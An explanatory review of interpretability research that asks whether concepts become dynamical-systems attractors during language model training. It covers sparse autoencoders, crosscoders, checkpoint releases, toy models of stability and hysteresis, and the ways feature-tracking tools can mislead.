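# Do concepts become attractors during language model training?

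## What is a feature, and how does training produce one?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. Training sets these numbers, starting from random values. Some developers save copies of the weights during training, and researchers have begun to use these copies to track how the model's internal features develop. A feature is, roughly, a pattern of activity that appears in response to one kind of input, such as the word "century" or program code about logging in.

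Tracked features often settle, meaning they come to respond to one kind of text and keep doing so until training ends. Settling alone does not show that a feature is an attractor, a state that training would return to after a disturbance. The feature might also stay the same because it keeps helping the model predict its training data, or because the weights hardly change late in training. The last possibility is easy to overlook, and it follows directly from how training works.

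### How training changes a model

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and ___". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a good model gives "sugar" a high one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "sugar" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The aim of training is to reduce the average loss over a very large number of tokens.

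The method is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and the list of all these answers is the gradient. It then shifts every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights together, t for the training step and L for the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Real training runs use refinements of this rule, most of which keep running averages of past gradients.

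The training rule doesn't refer to grammar, France or any other concept. Structure that helps prediction builds up because it lowers the loss, and the structure that is easiest to learn comes first. Trott describes a 2024 study in which Tyler Chang and co-authors examined models with about 124 million weights. Around step 1,000, the models' predictions most closely matched plain word frequencies. After that, they most closely matched predictions based on the preceding word alone, then on the preceding two, three and four words.

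Developers vary the learning rate during training. They start it near zero and raise it over the first part of the run (warm-up), because the first gradients are large and erratic, and large steps could push the weights to bad values. After the peak they lower it again (decay), often along a cosine curve or a straight line. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its models in full, finished training its OLMo 2 models by switching to selected data and lowering the rate in a straight line to zero. Its report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), also describes trials with higher peak rates. A higher peak made the main stage worse but the last stage more effective by about the same amount, so the final test scores were similar, though the models may still have differed internally.

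### Activations and the residual stream

When a model processes a text, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token at each layer, called the token's activation at that layer. In Pythia-1B, the main research model in *Learning to Read Out* (2026), each activation has 2,048 numbers.

Most language models today are transformers, and the layers of a transformer share a residual stream: a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write one layer like this, leaving out some rescaling:

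$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vector h is the stream after layer ℓ. The attention block, Attn, carries information from one token's position to another, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. Each block only adds its output to the stream, so the stream after any layer equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far.

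Weights shift a little at each training step, so activations shift a little too. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, put a limit on how much. Suppose the gradient never exceeds a size G, and a change in the weights moves an activation x by at most K times as much. Then

$$\| x_t - x_{t-1} \| \le \eta \, K \, G$$

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are idealised, and many small steps can still add up to a large change. But the learning rate multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation, so when it decays to zero, activations stop moving wherever they are. A feature may therefore stay fixed over the last few checkpoints because of the learning rate schedule.

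### Why single neurons mix meanings

A neuron is a single unit of the network whose activity is one number. Some neurons correspond to a single concept. Many others respond strongly to several things with no evident connection, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. A space with d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another. A model with many more features than that would have to give them directions that are nearly at right angles, and each neuron would then take part in many features. This works as long as few features are active at once, because each active feature interferes slightly with others. The residual stream gives another reason not to equate features with single neurons. No operation there singles out individual coordinates,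 so a feature can lie in any direction.

Barez and colleagues note that superposition remains a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and others in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were no more features than neurons. They add that methods inspired by superposition can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction also holds for only some concepts.

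### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that breaks activations into directions. It rebuilds each activation from a few of the candidate features in a long list called its dictionary. For a model's middle layers, the dictionary is usually four to eight times as long as the activation vector.

In the version that Xu and colleagues use, an encoder computes how active feature i is on an activation x:

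$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big( w_i \cdot (x - c\, b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_i \big)$$

The vector w and the number b are the feature's own encoder weights and bias. ReLU turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The constant c is 1 or 0, depending on whether the SAE first subtracts the decoder's bias. A decoder then puts the activation back together:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

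Each d is a decoder direction, the vector that a feature adds to the reconstruction. The SAE learns by gradient descent as well, on activations from a model whose weights stay fixed, and its loss is the average over many activations of

$$\| x - \hat{x} \|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The squared distance penalizes bad reconstruction. The sum penalizes switching features on, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Xu and colleagues also fix the length of every decoder direction at one. Otherwise, an SAE could reduce the sum by shrinking all its feature strengths and lengthening its directions to match, without switching any features off.

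In a toy example, activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, whose directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), are 120 degrees apart. All biases are zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. If a token's activation is (2, 0), the encoder takes its dot product with each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder then multiplies the first direction by 2, which reproduces (2, 0) exactly. Three features can share two dimensions this way as long as they appear one at a time.

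If the first feature is present at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, the activation is (1.5, 0.87), and the encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The SAE detects the first feature at strength 1.5 instead of 2 and misses the second. Its reconstruction is (1.5, 0), with a squared error of about 0.75. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the directions can overlap far less than they do here, but with a large dictionary they still overlap.

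The penalty also pushes feature strengths below their correct values. With λ at 0.1, the exact answer for (2, 0) has a loss of 0.2, while a slightly wrong strength of 1.95 has a lower loss of 0.1975. Barez and colleagues call this shrinkage. Top-k SAEs avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k most active features.

### What the tool finds and what a person names

A feature is a direction in activation space found by an SAE, together with the inputs on which it is active. A concept is what a person names after reading those inputs. Xu and colleagues did this reading by hand and acknowledge that it is subjective. Barez and colleagues are stricter, counting a structure as a feature of a concept only if turning it up or down also changes the model's behaviour where that concept is involved. The SAE's loss does not measure this effect.

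A neat label on a feature found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is weak evidence that training built anything in the model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for studying models as processes in time, point out that SAEs yield plausible-looking features even on an untrained model with random weights. Two SAEs that start from different random weights can also learn different features from the same model.

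Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level from concept-level features. A token-level feature is active mostly on one token, such as "century". A concept-level feature is active on tokens with related meanings. For example, a feature they label "user authentication" responds to both "authentication" and "getRole()". Features that respond to forms of one word, such as "arrive" and "arrives", count as weakly concept-level.

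Token-level features are typically present at the first checkpoint, before training begins. Each token starts with its own vector, which stays in the residual stream while the layers add to it, so the activations for different occurrences of "century" are already close together in an untrained model. "Authentication" and "getRole()" start from unrelated vectors, and their activations become similar only if training moves them closer. Training tends to do this where similar contexts require similar predictions, because a weight change that helps with one then helps with the other. Concept-level features are therefore the better place to look for signs of an attractor, since a feature that exists before training doesn't need an attractor to explain it.

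### Checkpoints and who publishes them

All of this depends on checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at particular steps of training. The best-known public set belongs to Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every thousand steps up to 143,000. Xu and colleagues counted the checkpoints that other developers had published, and the table adds two later releases from Ai2.

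| Model family | Size (weights) | Public intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 154 per model |
| Stanford CRFM GPT-2 | 124 and 355 million | 609 |
| Amber | 7 billion | 360 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 21 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | about 1,454 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 and 13 billion | about 964 |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | all, from every stage |
| Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 1,707 across five models |
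| OPT | 125 million to 175 billion | on request, for selected researchers |
| Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 | 0.6 to 405 billion | none |

Few studies use every checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out* uses 32 from each Pythia model, 20 of them from before step 10,000. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 21 from the first stage of Olmo 3, with a gap of 512,000 training steps between two of them. A feature could disappear and return within such a gap without anyone noticing.

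More language models are now released with checkpoints from earlier in training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the intermediate checkpoints from all training stages, together with the data and code. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) came with checkpoints from each major training stage of a 16-billion-weight model, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) came with the major intermediate checkpoints. On 2 December 2026 the European consortium OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B with earlier checkpoints and training logs, though the data for its final phase are still to come, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026).

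Most leading models are still released without training checkpoints. When Ai2 announced Olmicro on 30 November 2026, it said that researchers often have access only to the final weights. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases. Of these, 27 offered weights but little else, and none of the 27 gave access to its training code. The audit did not score checkpoints separately, but without code and data, nobody outside the company can continue a training run the way its developers would have. Partly because of the lack of checkpoints, Xu and colleagues worked with models of 124 million to 1.4 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones.

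Ai2 built Olmicro as a modern counterpart to Pythia. A summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Olmicro* (2026), lists training states among the released files, including the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that keeps running averages of past gradients. With the optimizer state, weights, data and code, a researcher can copy a checkpoint, change something in it, and continue training to see whether training reverses the change. This continuation is called a branch run.

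## What would make a concept an attractor of training?

Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time by a rule, has exact terms for the kind of return that a branch run can reveal. There is no established definition of a concept as an attractor of training, so the definitions here combine those terms with a few facts about how models learn.

### Fixed points, attractors and basins

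A dynamical system has a state, which contains everything that determines what happens next, and a rule for getting from one state to the next. If time moves in steps, the rule is an update map F:

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$$

A fixed point is a state that the map leaves unchanged. In continuous time, the rule instead gives the rate of change, x′, and a fixed point is a state where x′ is zero.

Some fixed points are unstable, like that of a pencil balanced on its tip, which the slightest push topples. Hunter (2011), in *Introduction to Dynamical Systems*, distinguishes two grades of stability. A fixed point is Lyapunov stable if states that start close enough to it stay close. It is asymptotically stable if nearby states also move towards it over time. A book on a table is stable only in the weaker sense, because after a small push it stays near its old position but doesn't slide back.

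An attractor can be a single point or a set of states. *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), lecture notes by the mathematician John Milnor, gives three conditions for an attracting set A. The map must carry A onto itself, states that start close enough to A must stay close, and every state in some region around A must approach it. The basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that approach A.

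In 1985, Milnor's *On the Concept of Attractor* compared several definitions of an attractor and proposed one that requires only that a randomly chosen starting state has some chance of ending up at the attractor. In one of Milnor's examples, each step moves a point on a circle from angle θ to θ + 1 − cos θ. Every starting angle ends at 0, but a tiny push forwards from 0 sends the point all the way round the circle before it returns. Separately started training runs could therefore all reach the same state even if that state were not stable against small pushes.

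The word "attractor" also suggests a pull. Milnor mentions in his lecture notes that a group of evolutionary biologists objected to it for that reason, and he explains that the term only describes where typical paths go.

### Training as an update map

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the gradient descent rule in a fuller form:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \, P_t \, \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

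B is the batch of text used at step t, and P is a rescaling that the optimizer computes from past gradients. The state therefore has to include the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights.

In the simplest case, each step uses all the data, the learning rate η is constant and there is no rescaling. Any minimum of the loss is then a fixed point, because the gradient there is zero, but it may be unstable. As Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, an isolated minimum attracts nearby weights if the curvature of the loss is below 2/η in every direction. Above that value, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. The learning rate therefore affects which states are attractors, as do the data.

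Actual training differs from this simple case in three ways. First, the data are random. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so a minimum of the average loss is usually not a fixed point, and the weights keep jittering around it. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) control for this randomness by giving two copies of a network the same random choices, including the same batches in the same order. Any difference between the copies at the end must then come from a difference in their starting weights.

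Randomness can also carry a state out of its basin. Farid cites a classical result that the average time a particle takes to escape a well of depth ΔU, under noise of strength D, grows in proportion to e^(ΔU/D). If the depth rises from 5 times the noise strength to 10 times, the average escape time becomes about 150 times longer. A state subject to noise can therefore behave like an attractor for a very long time without lasting forever. *Small Random Perturbations of Dynamical Systems and the Definition of Attractors* (Ruelle, 1981) proposes a separate definition of an attractor for systems with small random disturbances.

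A second difference is that the rule changes during training, because the learning rate follows a schedule and developers may switch to new data. Hunter calls such systems non-autonomous. Treating time as part of the state makes them autonomous, but then they have no fixed points, because time always increases. In training, "attractor" therefore makes sense only for a period in which the rule changes little. According to a theorem in Milnor's notes, a bounded attracting set persists under any small enough change in the map, though it may move slightly or shrink. The theorem doesn't cover lowering the learning rate to zero, which is too large a change.

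The third difference is that many sets of weights compute the same function. Chemnitz and colleagues use an example with two weights, a and b, and the loss (1 − ab)². Any pair whose product is 1 has zero loss, so the minima form a curve instead of a single point. Suppose training has reached a = 1 and b = 1, and someone raises a to 1.2. Gradient descent with small steps then brings the product back to 1, but with the weights at about a = 1.12 and b = 0.90 instead of their old values.

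Large networks have many such curves and surfaces. They also have exact duplicates, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections doesn't change the output. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) links such symmetries to the coexistence of many attractors in weight space. Some of those attractors may differ only in the order of their neurons, and so contain the same concepts.

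A test for a conceptual attractor therefore has to use a quantity measured from the model, such as the product ab in the small example. For a language model, it could be how well a feature distinguishes texts about a concept from other texts, or how much removing the feature raises the loss. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) uses a measure of the second type. At each checkpoint, the researchers keep only a few components of an activation, put the simplified activation back into the model, and check whether the model still produces the relevant output.

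Whether a concept counts as an attractor depends partly on which quantity is measured. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) disturbed training runs and measured how many steps performance took to recover. After one disturbance to the gradients, it took 113 steps. But performance can recover without any particular concept recovering, if the model learns another way to make the same predictions.

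### Three systems that settle at the same value

A toy example shows why return after a small push is not enough. Let x be a measurement of the kind just described, reduced to a single number. At x = 1 the model represents a concept in a certain way, and at x = −1 it has some other solution. The table gives three possible rules for x. In the fading system, a(t) represents the learning rate. It is 1 until time 5, then falls linearly to 0 at time 6.

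| System | Rule | Pushed to 0.9 at time 6, value at time 9 | Pushed to −0.3 at time 6, value at time 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-state | x′ = −2(x − 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two-state | x′ = x − x³ | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| Fading | x′ = −2a(t)(x − 1) | 0.90 | −0.30 |

If all three start at 0.1 and develop without disturbance, they are all within 0.001 of 1 by time 6. The three features would look equally stable to anyone who examined only the later checkpoints.

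The one-state and two-state systems also respond almost identically to small pushes. Near a fixed point, the slope of the rule determines how fast the system returns. The slope of −2(x − 1) is −2 everywhere, and the slope of x − x³ is 1 − 3x², which is also −2 at x = 1. If a push moves either system from 1 to 0.99, it is about 0.0014 away from 1 after one unit of time.

The two-state and one-state systems respond differently to a large push. The two-state system has attractors at 1 and −1 and an unstable fixed point at 0. In that system, x goes to 1 from any positive value and to −1 from any negative value, so a push from 1 to −0.3 moves it into the basin of −1. The one-state system has only one basin, so x returns to 1 from everywhere. The fading system returns to 1 exactly as the one-state system does before time 5, but once a(t) has reached zero, a push of any size is permanent.

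The two-state rule describes gradient descent with very small steps on the loss (x² − 1)²/4, which has two equally deep valleys. Farid also runs gradient descent on this loss with larger steps. At a learning rate of 1, the two minima stop being stable, and near 1.6 the state jumps irregularly between the valleys. Basins can also be more complicated than two halves of a line. Farid shows a driven oscillator with two wells whose basins have a smooth boundary under weak driving and a fractal one under stronger driving. Near a fractal boundary, two almost equal pushes can lead to different outcomes, so we can learn little about a basin's shape from a single push.

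### When history decides the outcome

So far the data have favoured neither solution in the two-state system. Adding a constant h gives

$$x' = x - x^3 + h$$

Here h represents how strongly the current data favour the concept. A positive h pushes x up towards the concept, and a negative h pushes x down.

The fixed points are the values of x for which h = x³ − x. This curve turns at x = 0.577 and x = −0.577, where h is −0.385 and 0.385. These two values of h are the switching points, exactly ±2/(3√3), and *Cusp bifurcation* (Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov, 2007) gives the general formula for them. When h is between them, there are two stable fixed points and one unstable one. Outside that range, there is only one fixed point, and it is stable.

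Suppose x starts at 1 with h at zero, and h then falls slowly. At h = −0.3 the data already count against the concept, yet x has dropped only to 0.79. At −0.385 the upper state disappears, and x falls to about −1.15. Bringing h back to −0.3, or even to zero, doesn't restore the concept, because the state x settles in depends on its history (hysteresis). The concept returns only when h rises above 0.385.

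The same equation shows how a concept could outlast the data that produced it. Suppose one model first trains with h at 0.5, where the only stable state is 1.19, so the concept forms from any starting point. Then h drops to zero and x settles at 1. A second model starts at −1 and trains only with h at zero, so it stays at −1. Both models now train on the same data, but without noise they would stay different however long they trained.

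In the one-state system, adding h moves the single fixed point to 1 + h/2. If h falls to −0.3, x falls to 0.85. If h then returns to zero, x goes back to 1 by the same route, so past data have no lasting effect.

### A weak claim and a strong one

"Concepts are attractors of training" can therefore mean two different things. The weak claim is that training restores a feature after a disturbance as long as the feature lowers the loss on the training data. All three toy systems satisfy this while their learning rate is well above zero, if the disturbance is small. Ordinary feature formation predicts it too, because damaging such a feature raises the loss and gradient descent tends to repair the damage. Evidence for the weak claim is still worth having, since a model might instead replace the damaged feature with something different, but the data are enough to explain the recovery.

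The strong claim is that the same current data allow several stable outcomes, that the run's history determines which one occurs, and that a concept can persist after the data that produced it are gone. Of the three toy systems, only the two-state one behaves this way. From here on, "conceptual attractor" means a concept that fits the strong claim.

A feature can persist after the training data change without being an attractor. If the new data never involve the concept, the gradient may hardly change the weights behind it, and the feature will stay where it is. An attractor should return after a small push during training on the new data, while a feature that persists only because nothing acts on it would stay where the push left it.

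Both claims concern training. Work on finished models also uses the word "attractor", but for a different dynamical system, since the weights no longer change. For example, *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) uses it for the average activation that texts about a concept produce at a given layer.

### Other reasons a feature can look stable

The simplest alternative is ordinary feature formation, in which a feature persists because it keeps helping prediction. The one-state system in the toy example represents this case, and its single fixed point meets the mathematical definition of an attractor. The dispute is over whether other stable outcomes exist and whether the outcome depends on history, so showing that a feature returns does not rule this explanation out.

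A feature might also be on a plateau, a stretch of slow change near an unstable state. If the two-state system starts at 0.001, it has reached only 0.02 after three units of time, and someone who stopped observing then might conclude that it had settled at 0. It passes 0.5 after about 6.4 units and reaches 0.95 less than 2 units later. Farid describes a related effect, known as a ghost, in which a system slows down near a stable state that no longer exists. With h at −0.39, just past the switching point, x lingers near 0.58 for roughly 30 units before it drops. Similarly, a concept that seems to outlast its data could be disappearing slowly.

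The falling learning rate is a third possibility, and the fading system is a toy model of it. The timing of a push matters as much as its size, because a feature that recovers at the peak learning rate may not recover near the end of the schedule.

Finally, the stability may come from the measuring tool. Xu and colleagues initialize each checkpoint's sparse autoencoder from the one they trained on the previous checkpoint. This makes features easier to follow, but it also biases each new autoencoder towards the old features. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that the reported stability of one type of sparse autoencoder came from how its developers initialized it and how they measured stability. The tests covered only a single class of images and one layer of one language model, and the paper acknowledges that results might differ in other settings. Even so, researchers who find stable features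 need to check that their tool would have detected a change.

An undisturbed training record cannot settle which of these explanations is right, even with a perfect tool and a checkpoint at every step, because a run shows the update rule only along the path it takes. Starting from 0.1, the two-state system moves towards 1 and never goes below 0.1. Another rule could match x − x³ between 0.1 and 1 but push every lower value upwards, so that it had only one attractor. A run starting from 0.1 would produce the same record under both rules.

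The same limit applies to records of real models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* followed features through saved checkpoints and found that most began to form around a specific point in training. Either ordinary feature formation or a system with several basins could produce that pattern. To tell which, researchers need to make training leave its original path by disturbing the model, training it from a different starting point or changing its data.

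## How are features followed across checkpoints, and what can the tools get wrong?

Researchers can tell that a feature came back after training was disturbed only if they can recognise the same feature before and after the disturbance. They have to extract each checkpoint's features with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint's activations may produce different lists of features.

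Researchers can link the lists from several checkpoints by training a separate SAE on each checkpoint and matching the features afterwards, by initializing each checkpoint's SAE from the previous checkpoint's, or by training a single larger network, called a crosscoder, on all the checkpoints. Errors in these methods can make a lasting feature seem to vanish, or make a changing feature seem stable and therefore easy to mistake for an attractor.

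### Matching separately trained SAEs

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one SAE need not correspond to feature 12 in another. To pair features, researchers compare their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

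Many features from two SAEs match poorly even when both SAEs are trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of the finished Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed, which sets the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met this criterion. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

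Someone who trained a new SAE on each of two checkpoints could therefore lose track of more than half of the features even if the model hadn't changed between them. Some of the lost features would be meaningful. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it predicted its activity well, but its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features occurred in just one. Training the SAEs longer raised the agreement, and using larger dictionaries lowered it.

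Paulo and Belrose also note that Gemma Scope's developers used the same seed for every SAE in this public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Another group got good results when it used these SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers, but Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the common starting weights.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted, for each feature in one SAE, how many of the other 95 contained a close match. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. The share of unstable features fell as the SAEs trained for longer, but levelled off at around 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

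Individual unstable features mattered little. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

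However, the unstable features of one SAE together span nearly the same part of activation space as those of another. If several of a model's features lie in one plane, two SAEs can both cover that plane with directions that are 50 degrees apart. The cosine of 50 degrees is 0.64, so no pair reaches 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. They acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

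A feature may therefore seem to disappear between two checkpoints only because the second SAE divided up the same plane differently. Researchers can guard against this by training several SAEs on each checkpoint and following only the features that appear in all of them, or by comparing whole subspaces. Following only stable features should lose little here, since their descriptions more often concern phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings, which are likelier candidates for a conceptual attractor. Matches will also fail if the whole activation space rotates between checkpoints. Procrustes alignment can correct for this by finding the rotation that best maps one set of activations onto another.

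### Starting each SAE from the previous one

SAE-Track, the method of Xu and colleagues, starts each SAE from the previous one, so every feature keeps its place in the list. This relies on a limit on how far one training step can move an activation. If activations barely move, the old features should almost fit the new checkpoint, and a little more training should correct them. For Pythia-410M, Xu and colleagues trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the later ones on 15 million each.

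The limit applies to a single step, though, and the saved checkpoints are much further apart. From step 23,000 onwards, Xu and colleagues used every fifth checkpoint, so consecutive SAEs are 5,000 training steps apart. They cite such gaps as one reason it isn't feasible to track every early feature to the end.

Starting each SAE from the previous one can also make features look more stable than they are in the model. The loss of an SAE has many local minima, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain the disagreement between seeds. An SAE that starts in one of these minima and trains only briefly will usually stay there if the minimum still exists at the new checkpoint. The SAE's own training therefore has basins of attraction, and a chain of SAEs can remain in one of them while the model changes. For example, if some features share a plane, each SAE in the chain will tend to keep the directions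 it started with, although an SAE trained from scratch might settle on others that fit just as well.

This is less worrying because Xu and colleagues use SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on the sum of feature strengths (an L1 penalty), which agree far better across seeds than top-k SAEs. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of the L1 type's features were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, though it also reconstructed activations less well. The chain also allows features to change, since some tracked features changed meaning and many changed direction.

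As a control, Xu and colleagues ran the chain backwards, starting with the SAE for the final checkpoint and retraining it step by step on earlier ones. They were concerned that features from early checkpoints might fill the dictionary and leave no room for complex features that form later, so that features would seem to converge only because of the order in which the SAEs were trained. The plots for the backward and forward chains show much the same pattern, but the paper gives no numbers for the comparison.

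The backward run is good evidence against that worry, but it doesn't remove the bias towards old features, because each SAE in the backward chain also starts from its neighbour's solution. Training new SAEs from random weights at several checkpoints would be a stricter test. Xu and colleagues trained one on the final checkpoint, and its loss, explained variance (the share of the variation in activations that a reconstruction captures) and number of active features were similar to those of the tracked SAE. But these are averages over the whole dictionary, and two SAEs can have similar values while containing different features.

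Their measure of how far a feature has formed would miss a feature that formed halfway through training and later dissolved. For each feature, they pick the 25 or so tokens in context that activate it most strongly at the final checkpoint, and check how similar the activations for those tokens were at earlier checkpoints. The measure also broke down early in the training of one small GPT-2 model, when the activations for all tokens came to point in almost the same direction. Xu and colleagues recommend tracking features only after such a collapse.

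### One code for all checkpoints

A crosscoder does away with matching. It is an SAE that takes in a token's activations from several checkpoints at once and describes all of them with a single list of feature strengths. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* applied the method to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. If x with index s is the token's activation at checkpoint s, the strength of feature i is

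$$f_i = \sigma\Big( b_i + \sum_s w_{i,s} \cdot x_s \Big)$$

and the reconstruction at checkpoint s is

$$\hat{x}_s = b_s + \sum_i f_i \, d_{i,s}$$

The function σ sets weak values to zero. Every checkpoint has its own encoder vectors w and decoder directions d, but the strengths f are common to all of them, apart from a threshold that can switch a feature off where its decoder direction is short. Training minimises

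$$\sum_s \| x_s - \hat{x}_s \|^2 + \lambda \sum_s \sum_i \Omega\big( f_i \, \| d_{i,s} \| \big)$$

where Ω is a penalty that keeps the number of active features low. In the simplest version, the L1 crosscoder, Ω(z) is just z.

The length of a feature's decoder direction at a checkpoint, called the decoder norm, is a sign of how strongly the feature is present there. If the model lacks the feature at checkpoint s, a long decoder direction there would add noise to the reconstruction and raise the penalty, so training should shrink it to nearly zero. Plotting a feature's decoder norm across all the checkpoints then gives a history of that feature.

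The researchers checked this reading with linear probes, which are simple classifiers. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict from the model's activation at that checkpoint whether the feature was active on the token. The probes made fewer errors where the decoder norm was larger. In a crosscoder with 6,144 features, the correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 across features.

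That is a strong correlation, but the correct answers for the probes came from the crosscoder, which computes the strengths from all 32 checkpoints together. The test therefore confirms that a feature's decoder norm is large at checkpoints where the model's activations separate the chosen tokens well. It can't show whether the model at a given checkpoint would have grouped those tokens by itself.

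### How the penalty can hide or split a feature

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of crosscoders to compare a base model with the chat model trained from it. Earlier work had found many features with a decoder norm of zero in the base model and concluded that the model learned these concepts during chat training. Most of these features turned out to exist in both models. This mistake can arise in two ways, and both could affect a comparison of checkpoints.

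The first is shrinkage, familiar from ordinary SAEs. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 at a late checkpoint and of length c at an early one, in a direction that no other feature uses. With an L1 penalty, the best reconstruction at the early checkpoint has the length p that minimises

$$(c - p)^2 + \lambda p$$

The answer is c − λ/2, or zero if c is below λ/2. If λ is 0.2, a feature of length 0.3 appears with length 0.2, and a feature of length 0.08 doesn't appear. In a training record, this would hide the earliest growth of a feature that develops gradually, so the feature would seem to start later and more abruptly than it did.

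The other problem, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling, is that the penalty doesn't distinguish one lasting feature from two short-lived ones. A feature with activation f and decoder norm 1 at both of two checkpoints has a penalty of 2λf. If two features with the same activation replace it, one with norms 1 and 0 and the other with norms 0 and 1, the reconstruction and the total penalty stay the same. A concept that persisted through training could then show up as one feature that disappears and another that appears in its place. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their L1 crosscoder, with one feature in each model and identical directions.

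They also developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a feature that seems to exist only in the chat model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations. The feature is specific to the chat model if this multiple is close to zero compared with the chat model's, and exists in both models if the two multiples are about equal. Running the same calculation on the base model's reconstruction error detects shrinkage, and running it on the reconstruction detects decoupling. Most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder assigned to the chat model alone failed this test.

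Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK, a top-k method that limits the number of active features per batch instead of per token. This penalizes splitting a feature in two, because the halves take up two places. Most of the features that this crosscoder assigned to the chat model alone passed the test. They also had the expected effect on behaviour. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 features by how specific to the chat model their decoder norms suggested they were. Adding the top half to the base model's activations closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few words of an answer, compared with 6% for the bottom half.

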